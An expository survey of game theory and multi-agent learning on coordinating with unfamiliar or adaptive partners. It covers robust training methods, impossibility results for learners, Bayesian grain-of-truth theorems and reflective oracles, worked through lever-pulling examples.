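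Wang and colleagues tested ROTATE on a foraging game and five kitchens from Overcooked, another cooking game, with 9 to 13 unfamiliar teammates in each. ROTATE had the highest average score in five of the six. In the other, a kitchen where each chef can work alone, an agent trained against partners who simply minimise its score did better. With its most difficult teammate, ROTATE's agent earned between 34% and 79% of the estimated best-response score, depending on the game. The final version of the algorithm departs from the worst-case objective by training the agent on a uniform sample of all the teammates created so far. Wang and colleagues feared that concentrating on the worst teammates would fill the training with partners whose conventions cannot be reconciled.

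Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, restrict the adversary differently, requiring its policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. In their introductory example, the adversary has an action that loses the team a point whatever the agent does. An unrestricted adversary always takes that action, and the agent learns nothing. The restriction rules the action out because it is never a best response, and the agent learns to choose between its own two actions with equal probability, which earns it at least 0.5 on average with any rational partner.

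To enforce the rule, Lauffer and colleagues train each adversary only to score well with a helper, which they call a manipulator. The manipulator plays so that the adversary, in adapting to it, learns a policy that the agent handles badly. In an Overcooked kitchen, this method found a partner with whom a self-play agent scored 4.6, compared with 240 with its own copy. The self-play agent expected both chefs to circle the room clockwise, and the partner went the other way. In a coin-collecting game, a self-play agent scored 0.98 in training but 0.16 against an adversary that maximised its regret, while an agent trained with a regret-based version of the method scored 0.93 and 0.84. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that their adversaries always end up rational, and the manipulators make training about three times slower.

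One can also keep the adversary close to the agent's training partner. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, replace the agent's average score with the minimum, over all partner strategies *p*, of *U*(*π*, *p*) + KL(*p*, *σ*)/*τ*, where *σ* is the training partner's strategy and the KL divergence measures how far *p* departs from it. When *τ* is close to zero, the adversary can hardly depart from *σ*, so the agent prepares almost entirely for its training partner. When *τ* is very large, the agent prepares for the worst possible partner.

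Qu and colleagues focus mainly on free-riding. Suppose two players each get 1 point if at least one of them works, and a player who works loses 0.4 points. In one equilibrium, one player does all the work and the other does none. If two players who each learned to do none in separate training runs are paired, they earn nothing. A risk-averse player does some of the work itself in case its partner stops working. Qu and colleagues prove that lopsided equilibria disappear in two-player games of this kind once *τ* is large enough. In a cooking game with a penalty for moving, a standard method that trains each agent for its own reward always produced a free-rider, while their method produced two chefs who both worked and scored higher. In a game of tag, their method did somewhat worse in training but held up better with new partners. They also trained small language models to solve school maths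 problems in pairs. Both models in a pair reached the right answer more often in all six pairings of different models, with the largest gain from 71.1% to 84.8% and the smallest from 60.5% to 62.2%.

None of these restrictions helps much with the lever game. All ten steady partners are competent if the required score is 0.9, and each is the best response to a partner who always pulls the same lever. Banning saboteurs therefore removes the partner who never pulls, but leaves the agent with a guaranteed score of 0.099 or a regret of 0.890. Staying close to the training partner doesn't help either. If that partner pulls lever 3 with probability 0.99 and spreads the rest over the other levers, a risk-averse agent with *τ* = 10 values lever 3 at 0.46 instead of 0.99. It still pulls lever 3, because every other lever is worth almost nothing to it, and so it still fails with a stranger who pulls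 lever 5.

An agent can therefore be robust only to a particular set of partners, and the choice of set can matter more than the choice of objective. In the lever game, an agent can guarantee itself 0.9 points if its only possible partner reasons as it does. If its partner could be any of the ten steady partners, it can guarantee at most 0.099 points, and if the absent partner is also possible, it can guarantee nothing.

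## A forgiving partner who keeps adapting

When a game repeats, an agent can learn about its partner by watching. This is easy if the partner never changes, but harder if the partner adapts, because the agent's actions while learning also change what the partner does next. Loftin and Oliehoek found that no learner can cooperate with every adaptive partner, even when the partner forgives every mistake.

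In this setting, Alice and Bob play the same game forever and care about their long-run average payoff per round. Alice knows the payoffs and sees Bob's moves but does not know his strategy.

### Two partners who never forgive

Alice picks a row, Bob picks a column, and both receive the number in the cell:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Safe column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

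One possible Bob opens with column 1 and stays there as long as Alice plays row 1. If she ever plays row 2, he moves to the safe column and never leaves it. Game theorists call this a grim-trigger strategy. Another possible Bob opens with column 2, stays there as long as Alice plays row 2, and moves permanently to the safe column if she ever plays row 1.

Alice has to make her first move before she has seen anything. If she plays row 1 with probability *p* and then sticks to the right row if she can, she averages 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* with the Bob who wants row 1, and 2 − *p* with the Bob who wants row 2. The smaller of these averages is largest at *p* = 1/2, where it is 1.5. No strategy earns 2 with both Bobs, because Alice can't undo a wrong first move, whatever she learns later.

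We can conclude little about learning from this failure, since any learner must make a first move and a hostile enough partner can punish it. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore looked for a condition on Bob that rules out permanent punishment.

### Degrees of forgiveness

They measure Alice's failure by adaptive regret, the long-run average she would have earned with the best strategy against this Bob, given how he would have reacted to it, minus the average she did earn. The more common measure, external regret, holds Bob's actual moves fixed and asks which single action would have done best against them. Once an unforgiving Bob has retreated to the safe column, both rows earn 1 against him, so Alice's external regret per round approaches zero. But her adaptive regret is 1, because the other opening move would have led to 2 points a round.

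A strategy for Bob is open-ended if, after any history, Alice can still get the best long-run average payoff possible with him by playing some fixed strategy from then on. It is flexible if, in addition, the same number of rounds is enough after every history to bring her average from that point on close to the best. Grim trigger is neither, because Bob defects forever once Alice has defected.

Fictitious play, one of the oldest models of learning in games, shows the difference. A player who uses it assumes that the partner's next move will follow the frequencies of the partner's past moves, and plays the best response. Suppose Alice and Bob choose between two levers, A and B, and earn 2 points if they match on A, 1 if they match on B and nothing otherwise. Alice has played B for 100 rounds and now changes to A. After *k* rounds of A, Bob expects lever A to earn 2*k*/(100 + *k*) and lever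 B to earn 100/(100 + *k*), so he switches to A only when *k* exceeds 50. Until then, both earn nothing. If she had played B for 1,000 rounds, he would have switched only after more than 500 rounds of A. Fictitious play is open-ended because Bob always switches eventually, but it is not flexible because no fixed number of rounds is enough for every history.

Alice can learn to cooperate with a flexible Bob in the game with the safe column. She tries each row for longer and longer stretches until one outlasts his delay and she sees what he rewards. A Bob who reacts only to her last few moves is flexible, because he soon forgets her mistakes. But Loftin and Oliehoek consider a limit on memory too restrictive, and requiring flexibility would exclude even fictitious play, so they ask about all open-ended partners.

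### The proof

If Bob always plays the safe column, Alice earns 1 in every round whichever row she picks, so she learns nothing from her payoffs.

Alice may eventually settle on one row. Suppose that by round 500 she has chosen row 1 for good. She then does badly against a Bob who plays the safe column for 500 rounds, and after that plays column 2 whenever her last move was row 2 and the safe column otherwise. Alice never tries row 2 again, so she earns 1 per round forever, although row 2 would have earned her 2. Bob is still open-ended, because she could switch to row 2 at any time and be rewarded.

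Or she may never settle, and keep switching rows in case Bob has changed. Suppose she plays row 1 for one round, row 2 for two, row 1 for four, row 2 for eight, and so on. She fails with a Bob who rewards either row, but only after she has stayed with it for one round longer than her current stretch will last. He demands two rounds in the first stretch, three in the second, five in the third and nine in the fourth, and plays the safe column until she meets a demand. If she had stayed with row 1 from the start, he would have joined her in the third round. Her growing patience doesn't help, because his demands grow with it. He is open-ended because each demand is finite, but he is not flexible because the demands have no upper limit.

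Alice can also randomise, so that she settles in some plays of the game and not in others. In this game, Bob can respond by combining both tricks. He rewards only the row on which she is less likely to settle, and only after she has stayed there so long that she would almost certainly have left by then if she were ever going to. If he allows a chance of *δ*/2 that she outlasts his demand without having settled in the first stretch, *δ*/4 in the second, *δ*/8 in the third and so on, the total chance stays below *δ*. She is then rewarded with probability at most 1/2 + *δ* and averages at most 1.5 + *δ*. A forgiving Bob can therefore hold her to practically the same 1.5 as the two unforgiving ones.

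Loftin and Oliehoek's theorem covers games with *N* actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. For every learning strategy, some open-ended partner causes an adaptive regret of at least

½ × ((*N* − 2)/*N* − *δ*)²,

where *δ* can be as small as one likes. With ten actions the bound is about ½ × 0.8² = 0.32, and as the number of actions grows it approaches 0.5. On this scale, matching pays 1 and the safe column pays 0.5, so at the limit Alice gains almost nothing from learning. In the game above, the bound is not tight. With ten rows instead of two, there is always a row on which Alice settles with probability at most 0.1, so the combined Bob leaves her unrewarded about nine times in ten and her regret is about 0.45.

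### How much depends on a tailor-made Bob

The theorem takes Alice's strategy as given and then constructs a Bob to defeat it. No single open-ended Bob defeats every Alice, because each can be won over by some fixed strategy. If Alice knew that Bob was following one of a thousand known open-ended rules, she could try them one at a time, playing the row that each rule rewards for as long as it requires. Wrong guesses would not hurt her in the long run. By contrast, the two grim-trigger Bobs are together enough to defeat every possible Alice.

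The theorem therefore rules out only a guarantee that covers all partners. Learners may still succeed with the partners they are likely to meet. In the abstract of a talk on ad hoc teamwork, Loftin and Oliehoek conclude that any definition of good teamwork that some algorithm can satisfy must restrict the class of partners. They leave open whether one class could include all reasonable strategies, or whether a designer always needs background information about the partners.

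The proof also allows Bob to follow a strategy that no computer could carry out, and Loftin and Oliehoek left open whether the result holds if he must be computable. It does, at least in the game above, if Alice runs a program that uses no randomness. Bob runs a copy of her program and plays the safe column for as long as she does what the program would do against a safe-column player. If she ever departs from it, he copies her last move from then on. Because Alice follows the program, she never departs from it and earns 1 forever. But at any point, she could depart from it and earn 2 by repeating one of the two rows.

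Randomness makes the question harder because Bob then needs to know how likely Alice is to stay on a row forever, and he cannot find this out by simulating her for any finite time. The later papers that build on the theorem do not address the question, which still appears to be open.

### Partners whose memories fade

Loftin and Oliehoek's Bobs have to remember how long Alice has stayed on a row and what she did before. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) examines how much Bob can remember before learning becomes impossible. It uses a measure that equals adaptive regret when nobody's memory is limited. In the worst case, if Bob remembers everything, the learner's total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

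Limiting Bob's memory to the last few rounds is not enough to make him forgiving if he also remembers his own moves, because he can use them to record what happened earlier. The grim-trigger Bob needs to remember only one round. If the players chose row 1 and column 1 last time, he repeats column 1, and otherwise he plays the safe column. Once he has played safe, he remembers that move in the next round and plays safe again, and this repeats for ever.

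Liu and colleagues obtain low regret when the influence of the past fades. Under their main condition, once the last *n* rounds are fixed, changing earlier rounds can multiply the probability of any action only by a factor between 1 − *γ*^(*n*+1) and its reciprocal, for some constant *γ* below 1. With *γ* = 0.5 and *n* = 9, the probability changes by at most about 0.1 per cent. The condition also applies with *n* = 0, where it limits how much Bob can react to the whole history. With *γ* = 0.5, a Bob who plays column 1 with probability 0.9 after one history must play it with probability at least 0.45 after every other. One of their algorithms, which minimises a simplified form of the regret, requires *γ* to be at most 1/8 in two-player games. This Bob must then play column 1 with probability at least about 0.79 after every history, so he hardly adapts.

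Another of their algorithms allows Bob to react more strongly. It works if he has a limited memory, changes his strategy slowly, and plays every action with at least some small probability in every round. Accidents break the grudge. Suppose the grim-trigger Bob plays column 1 by mistake in one round out of a hundred. If Alice happens to be on row 1, the last round looks like cooperation to him, and he starts cooperating again.

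### Partners who adapt for a reason

The Bobs in the proof share Alice's payoffs but behave strangely. While Alice stays on row 2 for 512 rounds, the Bob who demands 513 collects 1 point a round instead of the 2 he could have had. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest requiring that Bob adapt rationally, and they mention two ways to make this precise. In computational rationality, Bob does the best he can with the computing power he has. In a cognitive hierarchy, players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. Level 0 follows a simple rule, and each higher level plays a best response to a mixture of the levels below it.

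In their 2023 model of sensible agents, Loftin and colleagues used low external regret as one test of rationality. A Bob who outwaits Alice fails this test. When her stretches double in length, she has spent about two thirds of all rounds on her current row by the end of each long stretch. The matching column would then have averaged about 1.33, while Bob earned 1 by playing safe. But if Alice alternates between the rows, each matching column would have averaged 1, the same as the safe column. Neither player then has any external regret, and they can keep earning 1 for ever even though 2 is available.

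The model's second requirement, that sensible agents cooperate with others of their class, prevents this within a class but does not rule out secret codes that outsiders cannot guess. For games in which each player's payoffs are private, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* that the two requirements together are not enough to make it possible to cooperate with a group at the first meeting. They then asked how much an outsider would have to see of the group's members playing one another.

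Suppose that the members have two actions and identify themselves in the first five rounds. There are then 2^10 = 1,024 possible joint openings. If all are equally likely and Alice has seen *M* of them, she fails when she meets an unseen opening and guesses any of her own five moves wrongly, which happens with probability (1 − *M*/1,024) × 31/32. She must have seen at least 919 openings to bring this below 10 per cent. If a partner who spots an outsider may then do anything, she practically has to memorise the openings.

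Alice needs much less when her partners must keep their external regret low whatever happens. Loftin and colleagues propose that she imitate the group only in the opening rounds, until play reaches an efficient pattern, and then commit to a strategy that gives her partner a reason to keep to that pattern. In the game with the safe column, once the pair has reached row 1 and column 1, Alice can repeat row 1 forever, and Bob would build up regret if he left column 1. Loftin and colleagues' bound on the imitation error includes a factor equal to the number of actions raised to the power 2(*t* + 1), where *t* is the number of rounds imitated. With two actions, this factor is 4,096 for five rounds and about 6 × 10^60 for a hundred. The method relies on the group cooperating well within the rounds that Alice imitates.

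### Training with partners of limited repertoire

A designer without recordings can simulate partners who adapt sensibly, but only up to a limit. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) gives the example of two strangers who each speak several languages but share only some of them. Each may try a few before they settle on the best one they share. An agent that has trained only with single-language partners learns to follow whatever language it hears first, and never finds out whether a new partner speaks a better one.

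Sriraman and colleagues build their training partners as a cognitive hierarchy. Level-0 agents come from self-play, and each follows one convention. The researchers group these agents by convention, based on how well they score with one another. Each level-1 agent trains with partners from only some of the conventions, so it can adapt only among those. The final, level-2 agent trains with both level-0 and level-1 agents, and has to work out whether it can lead its partner to a more valuable convention or must follow the partner's.

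They tested the method in three settings: a twenty-round game of matching actions, a task in which two agents must meet at one of six landmarks, and a simulated factory job that the pair can do in five ways. The table compares the method's normalised scores when every convention has a different value with the best score among seven versions of rival methods. The adaptive partners are level-1 agents with limited repertoires.

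| Task | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Fixed partners: best rival | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 36.6 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 60.6 | 56.5 | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Factory job | 44.7 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 14.5 |

The small lead in the matching game understates the difference, because the rival that scored 48.1 with adaptive partners scored only 29.0 with fixed ones, and the rival that did best with fixed partners scored 24.0 with adaptive ones. In the factory job, rivals often deadlocked, with each agent waiting for the other to commit.

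The ConventionPlay agent's gains come from probing its partner. When the partner was fixed on the least valuable convention in the matching game, the agent tried other actions for three to six rounds, while most rival agents adopted the partner's convention within one to three. Sriraman and colleagues report that probing lowered scores with fixed partners by 0 to 5 per cent. But in a version of the factory job where only some conventions differed in value, the agent scored 74.3 with fixed partners, nearly 9 per cent below the best rival's 81.3.

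These results do not weaken the theorem, since the simulated partners follow Alice's lead within a few rounds if they can follow it at all. In a twenty-round game, a Bob who waited thirty rounds before adapting would look exactly like one who never adapts. The training also prepares the agent only for partners at lower levels than its own. It never practises with another agent that is probing its partner in the same way, so it never has to predict a partner who is trying to predict it.

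## Two Bayesian learners who must predict each other

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over its partner's strategies, updates it by Bayes's rule as it observes play, and plays a best response to its current beliefs. This works well if the prior includes the partner's strategy. When both players learn this way, each one's strategy depends on its beliefs about the other, so it becomes hard for either prior to include the other's actual strategy.

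### Two levers and two copiers

Alice and Bob repeatedly pull one of two identical levers, A and B, and score 1 point each time they match. Alice is certain that Bob always pulls the same lever, and thinks A slightly more likely. Bob is just as certain about Alice, but thinks B slightly more likely. In the first round Alice pulls A and Bob pulls B. Alice concludes that Bob always pulls B, and Bob concludes that Alice always pulls A, so in the second round Alice pulls B and Bob pulls A. Each has now seen the other change levers, which had probability zero under their priors. Updating by Bayes's rule would mean dividing by zero, so their new beliefs are undefined.

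Both players reasoned well from the assumption that their partner always pulls the same lever. The best response to such a partner is to guess once and then copy. But a player who copies may switch levers, so each player follows a strategy that the other has ruled out.

Suppose they both add copiers to their lists. Each now thinks the other either always pulls the same lever or opens with one and then copies their partner's last pull. If Alice pulls A and Bob pulls B in the first round, Alice thinks that Bob is either fixed on B or about to copy her and pull A. If she thinks copying is likelier, she stays on A, and otherwise she moves to B. If both players think copying is likelier, both stay, each concludes that the other is fixed, and both switch in the third round. If both think a fixed lever is likelier, both move in the second round, each concludes that the other is a copier, and both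 stay in the third round, expecting to be copied. Either way, each player's third-round pull is one the other had ruled out. They succeed only if their priors differ so that one stays while the other moves.

A prior can also be broad enough that it never treats any move as impossible. Suppose each player thinks that the other pulls A with some constant probability and rules out no value of it. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, notes that, with a standard form of this prior, the players behave exactly as in fictitious play, where each responds to the frequencies of the other's past moves. Let Alice start as if she had already seen Bob pull A once and B half a time, and let Bob start as if he had seen her pull A half a time and B once. Alice pulls A and Bob pulls B. Alice's tallies are now 1 for A and 1.5 for B, so she moves to B, while Bob moves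 to A for the same reason. The next round reverses both tallies again, and the two keep swapping levers forever. They never match, although in every round each puts the probability of matching above one half.

### A grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found a condition in 1993 that rules out both failures. Let *P* be the true probabilities of everything that could happen in the repeated game, and let *Q* be the probabilities Alice expects. Her belief contains a grain of truth if *Q* = *λP* + (1 − *λ*)*P*′, where *λ* is greater than zero and *P*′ can be any other set of probabilities. Her belief meets this condition if her prior gives Bob's actual strategy any positive probability, however small. The theorem needs only a slightly weaker condition, absolute continuity, which means that anything with probability zero under *Q* also has probability zero under *P*.

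The condition covers infinite sequences of play as well as finite ones. The fictitious players satisfy it for any finite number of rounds, since their priors give every finite run of pulls some probability. But Bob in fact alternates forever, and the prior gives that infinite sequence probability zero.

A small grain is enough because it grows each time Bob surprises Alice, just as each miss at least halved the list of 1,000 possible partners in the earlier two-lever game. Suppose Bob's true strategy is deterministic and Alice initially gives it a probability of 1 per cent. Each move to which she had given a probability of one half or less at least doubles that figure, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, so he can make at most six such moves.

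Kalai and Lehrer proved that if both players' beliefs meet the condition and both play a best response to their beliefs, their forecasts become accurate and their play comes arbitrarily close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, and in an approximate one neither could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. The players may rotate among several equilibria instead of settling on one.

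*Limits to Rational Learning* (Levy, 2014) shows with a six-player game that the word "approximate" is necessary. Four of the players randomise, and an error of *δ*³ in their beliefs about another player moves their probabilities away from one half by *δ*, so an error of one in a million moves them by one percentage point. Levy lets the errors shrink over time so that the sum of *δ*³ is finite, which preserves the grain of truth, but the sum of *δ*² is infinite, which lets an observer distinguish the play from that of any exact equilibrium.

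For coordination, a bigger limitation is that an equilibrium can be poor. Suppose matching on A now earns each player 2 points and matching on B earns 1, and each player thinks the other is fixed on B with probability 0.75 and on A with probability 0.25. The expected score is 0.5 from pulling A and 0.75 from pulling B, so both pull B. Each sees the other pull B and becomes certain, correctly, that this will continue. They earn 1 point a round forever when they could have earned 2.

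No later observation will correct them. If Bob would in fact copy Alice, she could give up one round's point by pulling A and earn 2 in every round after that. She doesn't try, because she is certain he would stay on B. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is about forecasts of what actually happens, so it doesn't cover Alice's mistake about how Bob would respond if she pulled A. Her adaptive regret, the measure Loftin and Oliehoek used, is 1 point a round.

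### Why the condition is hard to meet

Some small sets of strategies give two learners a grain of truth. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response is to cooperate until the other's defection seems close and then defect, which is also a strategy of this kind. The pair ends up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. If the players add tit-for-tat to the set, the best response is no longer in the set, as happened when Alice and Bob added copiers.

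Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised his earlier result and proved that this happens in a large class of games. Suppose each player has in mind a set of strategies that the other might use. In those games, no beliefs and sets can meet all of these conditions:

- Learnability: if both players use strategies from the sets, each one's forecasts of the other's next move become accurate in almost all rounds.
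- Consistency: each set contains a strategy that is a best response, or as nearly one as anybody could ask, to that player's own beliefs.
- Caution and symmetry: if a strategy is in one set, simple variations on it are in both. These include the same rule with the levers swapped, the same rule in the hands of the other player, and at least one version that doesn't randomise.

The last condition prevents the players from building an equilibrium into their beliefs. The set of all strategies with a memory of at most five rounds meets this condition, and so does the set of all strategies that a computer program could carry out.

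The proof uses what Nachbar calls an evil twin. Suppose Alice follows a deterministic strategy. Bob sees the same history as she does, so he could use her rule to work out her next pull and then pull the other lever. By caution and symmetry, Alice must consider this Bob possible. If she met him, she would score nothing in any round. By learnability, she would come to foresee this and know that tossing a coin would earn her half a point a round on average. Her strategy would then no longer be a best response to her beliefs, which violates consistency.

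Randomising doesn't help her. If a randomised strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy that picks only actions the randomised one might have taken. The caution condition ensures that one of these is in the set, and the evil twin argument has already ruled it out as a best response.

This argument works however patient the players are, if the most a player can guarantee with one fixed action is less than the player could earn by responding to the odds of the partner's actions, even the worst odds for the player. These two amounts are 0 and 0.5 with two identical levers, and 0 and about 0.099 in the ten-lever game. In the game with the safe column from the previous section, Bob can guarantee himself 1 point by playing safe, and Alice can always hold him to 1, so the theorem covers only players who care little about the future. The theorem doesn't apply to the Prisoner's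 Dilemma at all, because defecting is the better action in any single round, whatever the partner does.

Enlarging the sets doesn't help either, because the best response to more complicated partners is more complicated still. If the players allow every strategy, consistency is easy but learnability fails. Whatever forecasting rule Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that always pulls the lever she considers less likely, or either lever if she considers them equally likely, so her forecast is always wrong by at least one half.

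Nachbar claims only that caution alone can't guarantee that learners succeed, not that they will usually fail. He concludes that players who both optimise and predict must have done much of their coordinating before the first round. Sanjeev Goyal and Maarten Janssen raise a similar objection to proofs that rational players learn to coordinate, arguing that these proofs already assume some convention.

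### Partners with private tastes

Nachbar's theorem assumes that the players know each other's payoffs and puts conditions on their beliefs. Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), drop the conditions on beliefs but make the payoffs private.

In their example, two people play matching pennies for prizes. If both show heads, the second player buys the first an ice cream, and if both show tails, a milkshake. If the first shows heads and the second tails, the first buys the second a Coke, and if the first shows tails and the second heads, a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes the prizes.

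Suppose first that each cares only about the current round. Both players cannot be sure of what they will do and also predict each other correctly, because whoever is about to lose would switch. At least one of them must therefore randomise, and a rational player randomises only when both options are worth exactly the same. If the second player expects heads with probability 0.127, her own payoffs have to satisfy

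0.127 × (buying an ice cream) + 0.873 × (eating chips) = 0.127 × (drinking a coke) + 0.873 × (buying a milk shake).

Her tastes were drawn once from a continuous range, so they have zero chance of satisfying any one equation of this kind. Her forecast can depend only on her initial beliefs and the moves so far, so only countably many such equations could ever arise, and the chance that her tastes satisfy any of them is also zero. Therefore, at least one player makes a bad forecast in every round.

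The full theorem also covers players who plan ahead. It starts from a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions. Foster and Young add small, private, random amounts to the payoffs. The players are perfectly rational, know the distribution of these amounts, and learn only from each other's actions. If the amounts are small enough, then for any priors and learning rules, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play never comes close to equilibrium.

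The argument fails for two players who both want to match. If Bob predicts that Alice will pull A for certain, he pulls A too, and both predictions come true without either player randomising. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to strangers who share a goal, but it does apply to some partners if "arbitrary" includes people whose interests conflict with the agent's. If the random amounts are normally distributed, there is some chance of failure in any game, because amounts with no upper limit may turn it into a contest.

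### Learning only what a sensible partner would do

An evil twin in the lever game also scores nothing, so he hurts himself as much as he hurts Alice. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Alice doesn't need to be able to predict him. Norman relaxes Nachbar's learnability condition so that the players must learn to predict only the play that results when both of them (nearly) optimise. The relaxed condition still conflicts with Nachbar's other conditions in matching pennies, where a partner who mismatches on purpose is doing what is best for himself, but not in many coordination games.

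Norman gives a positive example for coordination games in which both players have the same actions and the equilibria are exactly the outcomes where their actions match. Each player believes that the other's behaviour depends on at most the last *κ* rounds, and has a uniform prior over all such strategies. Unlike a uniform prior over every possible strategy, this prior lets a player learn, because the same situations recur when memory is limited. With two levers and *κ* = 1, the previous round has four possible outcomes, so four probabilities describe a partner's play after the opening round. With *κ* = 5, 1,024 are needed.

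Norman shows that, for a large enough *κ*, some nearly optimal strategies in this set lead the players to a lasting match. The players eventually repeat their last pull after a match and choose at random after a mismatch. If they used this rule from the start with two levers, they would mismatch once on average before their first match, and the chance of no match in the first ten rounds would be 1 in 1,024.

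Both players have to know what the memory limit is. If they knew only that some limit existed, the partner could always do something new in a situation that had not come up yet. The example shows that suitable strategies exist, not that every nearly optimal strategy would work. Two players who chose different nearly optimal strategies might still fail to coordinate, so coordination now depends partly on the choice among good responses as well as on the prior.

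### Strategies that can ask about each other

When Alice and Bob added copiers to their lists, they delayed the failure from the second round to the third. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern. Adding Bob's best response to Alice's list changes her best response, which Bob must then add to his list, and so on without end. The players need a set that already contains the best responses to beliefs about the set itself.

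Leike and colleagues constructed one with a reflective oracle, a device Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary source of answers that a program may consult. A reflective oracle takes a program, an input and a number *p*, and answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. The program may consult the same oracle. If the true probability is above *p*, the oracle must answer yes, and if it is below *p*, the oracle must answer no. If it is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

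The last rule removes a paradox. A program could query the oracle on whether it will itself output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always returns yes, the program always outputs 0, so yes was wrong. If it always returns no, the program always outputs 1, so no was wrong. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle may then return either answer with any probability. Some programs run forever without any output, and the oracle may divide their missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1, so it can't be used to find out whether a program will ever stop.

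Leike and colleagues consider the set of all programs that can consult the oracle. To choose between two levers, a Bayesian agent builds a program that outputs 1 with probability (*V*(A) − *V*(B) + 1)/2, where *V* is the long-run value of pulling a lever, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. The oracle answers yes if A has the higher value and no if B does, and may randomise only if the values are equal. The best response is therefore also a program that consults the oracle, so it belongs to the set, as does every ordinary computable strategy.

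This doesn't contradict Nachbar's theorem. The beliefs are learnable and consistent, and a program can easily swap its levers, so the condition that fails must be the one requiring a deterministic version of each strategy. Leike and colleagues observe that deterministic best responses always exist but are typically not in their set. The Bob who always does the opposite of Alice's forecast causes no problem here either. If he has to ask the oracle for her forecast, the consistent outcome is that she gives each lever a probability of one half and he pulls each lever half the time, so her forecast is right.

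With the grain of truth in place, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem implies that Bayesian agents of this kind converge to approximate equilibrium in a repeated game if they all know the game and know that the others are Bayesian too. Leike and colleagues show that without this knowledge they can fail. In their example, two agents play matching pennies without being told the rules. One repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads and wins only a third of the time. The second agent never changes, because its prior assigns a high probability to permanent punishment if it does. Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this failure. They draw one hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act as if it were true for a while before drawing again. They explore enough that, in any computable game, the probability that each is playing an approximate best response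 approaches 1.

### What the two players must already share

No computer could run these agents exactly. For any computable forecasting rule Alice might use, a computable partner could run the same rule and do the opposite of what it predicts. So no computable rule can learn to predict every computable partner, which these agents can do. Leike and colleagues prove the weaker result that a computer can approximate a suitable oracle. The computer answers the first few questions to limited precision, checks the answers for contradictions, and revises them when it can't extend them. Every answer eventually settles, but there is no way to tell when it has.

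The players must also use the same oracle, and there is more than one. Suppose that Alice and Bob face the two identical levers. Each asks the oracle whether the other pulls A with probability above one half, then pulls A if the answer is yes and B if it is no. Exactly three sets of answers are consistent with what the players then do. If the oracle answers yes about both, both pull A. If it answers no about both, both pull B. If it answers yes about each with probability one half, each pulls A with probability one half.

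If both players use the first oracle, or both use the second, they match from the first round. If both use the third, they match half the time. If Alice uses the first and Bob the second, each expects a match, but they mismatch. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), which extends the approach, describes the oracle as selecting a commonly known fixed point for the players' beliefs about each other. A shared oracle is therefore already a convention. Approximating an oracle doesn't remove the problem, because the search involves arbitrary choices from its first step, and players who make them differently can end up with different oracles.

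Meulemans and colleagues instead solve the problem with a predictor that can reason about worlds containing agents that use the same predictor, and they prove that such a predictor exists. Its prior covers every computable world, so it cannot be computable either, and the agents have to share it as they would an oracle.

The agents of Meulemans and colleagues also predict their own actions. An ordinary Bayesian agent treats its own choice as coming from outside the world it predicts, whereas these agents have hypotheses about a world that includes themselves. They can therefore take their own actions as evidence of what a similar agent will do. Given a grain of truth, they converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similarly others act. Those beliefs may be wrong about choices that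 nobody makes, and convergence to an equilibrium based on the true similarities requires further conditions.

Believing that similar agents reason alike is of limited help when the levers are identical. If Alice is certain that Bob will pull whatever she pulls, she expects a full point from lever A and from lever B, so she has no reason to prefer one. Whether they match then depends on how each breaks the tie.

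### Describing only part of a partner

A learner could also try to predict only part of its partner's behaviour. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop this idea in 2020 under the name infra-Bayesianism. In their theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each of its policies by the worst distribution in the set. A hypothesis can therefore describe one aspect of the partner and leave the rest open. For example, Alice's hypothesis might be that if she stays on one lever for three rounds, Bob will match her at least 80 per cent of the time afterwards. This is true of many strategies that are far too complicated for her to describe in full, so she needs a much weaker condition than the original grain of truth.

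The theory has guarantees for some problems in which a single agent faces an uncertain or hostile environment, but no theorem appears to guarantee that two such learners will coordinate well with each other. The lever game shows one difficulty. If Alice and Bob each expect the other to switch levers, she stays on A and he stays on B. Both give up that hypothesis at the same moment, unless something outside the game has made one of them more patient.

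## Identical levers pulled once, without shared labels

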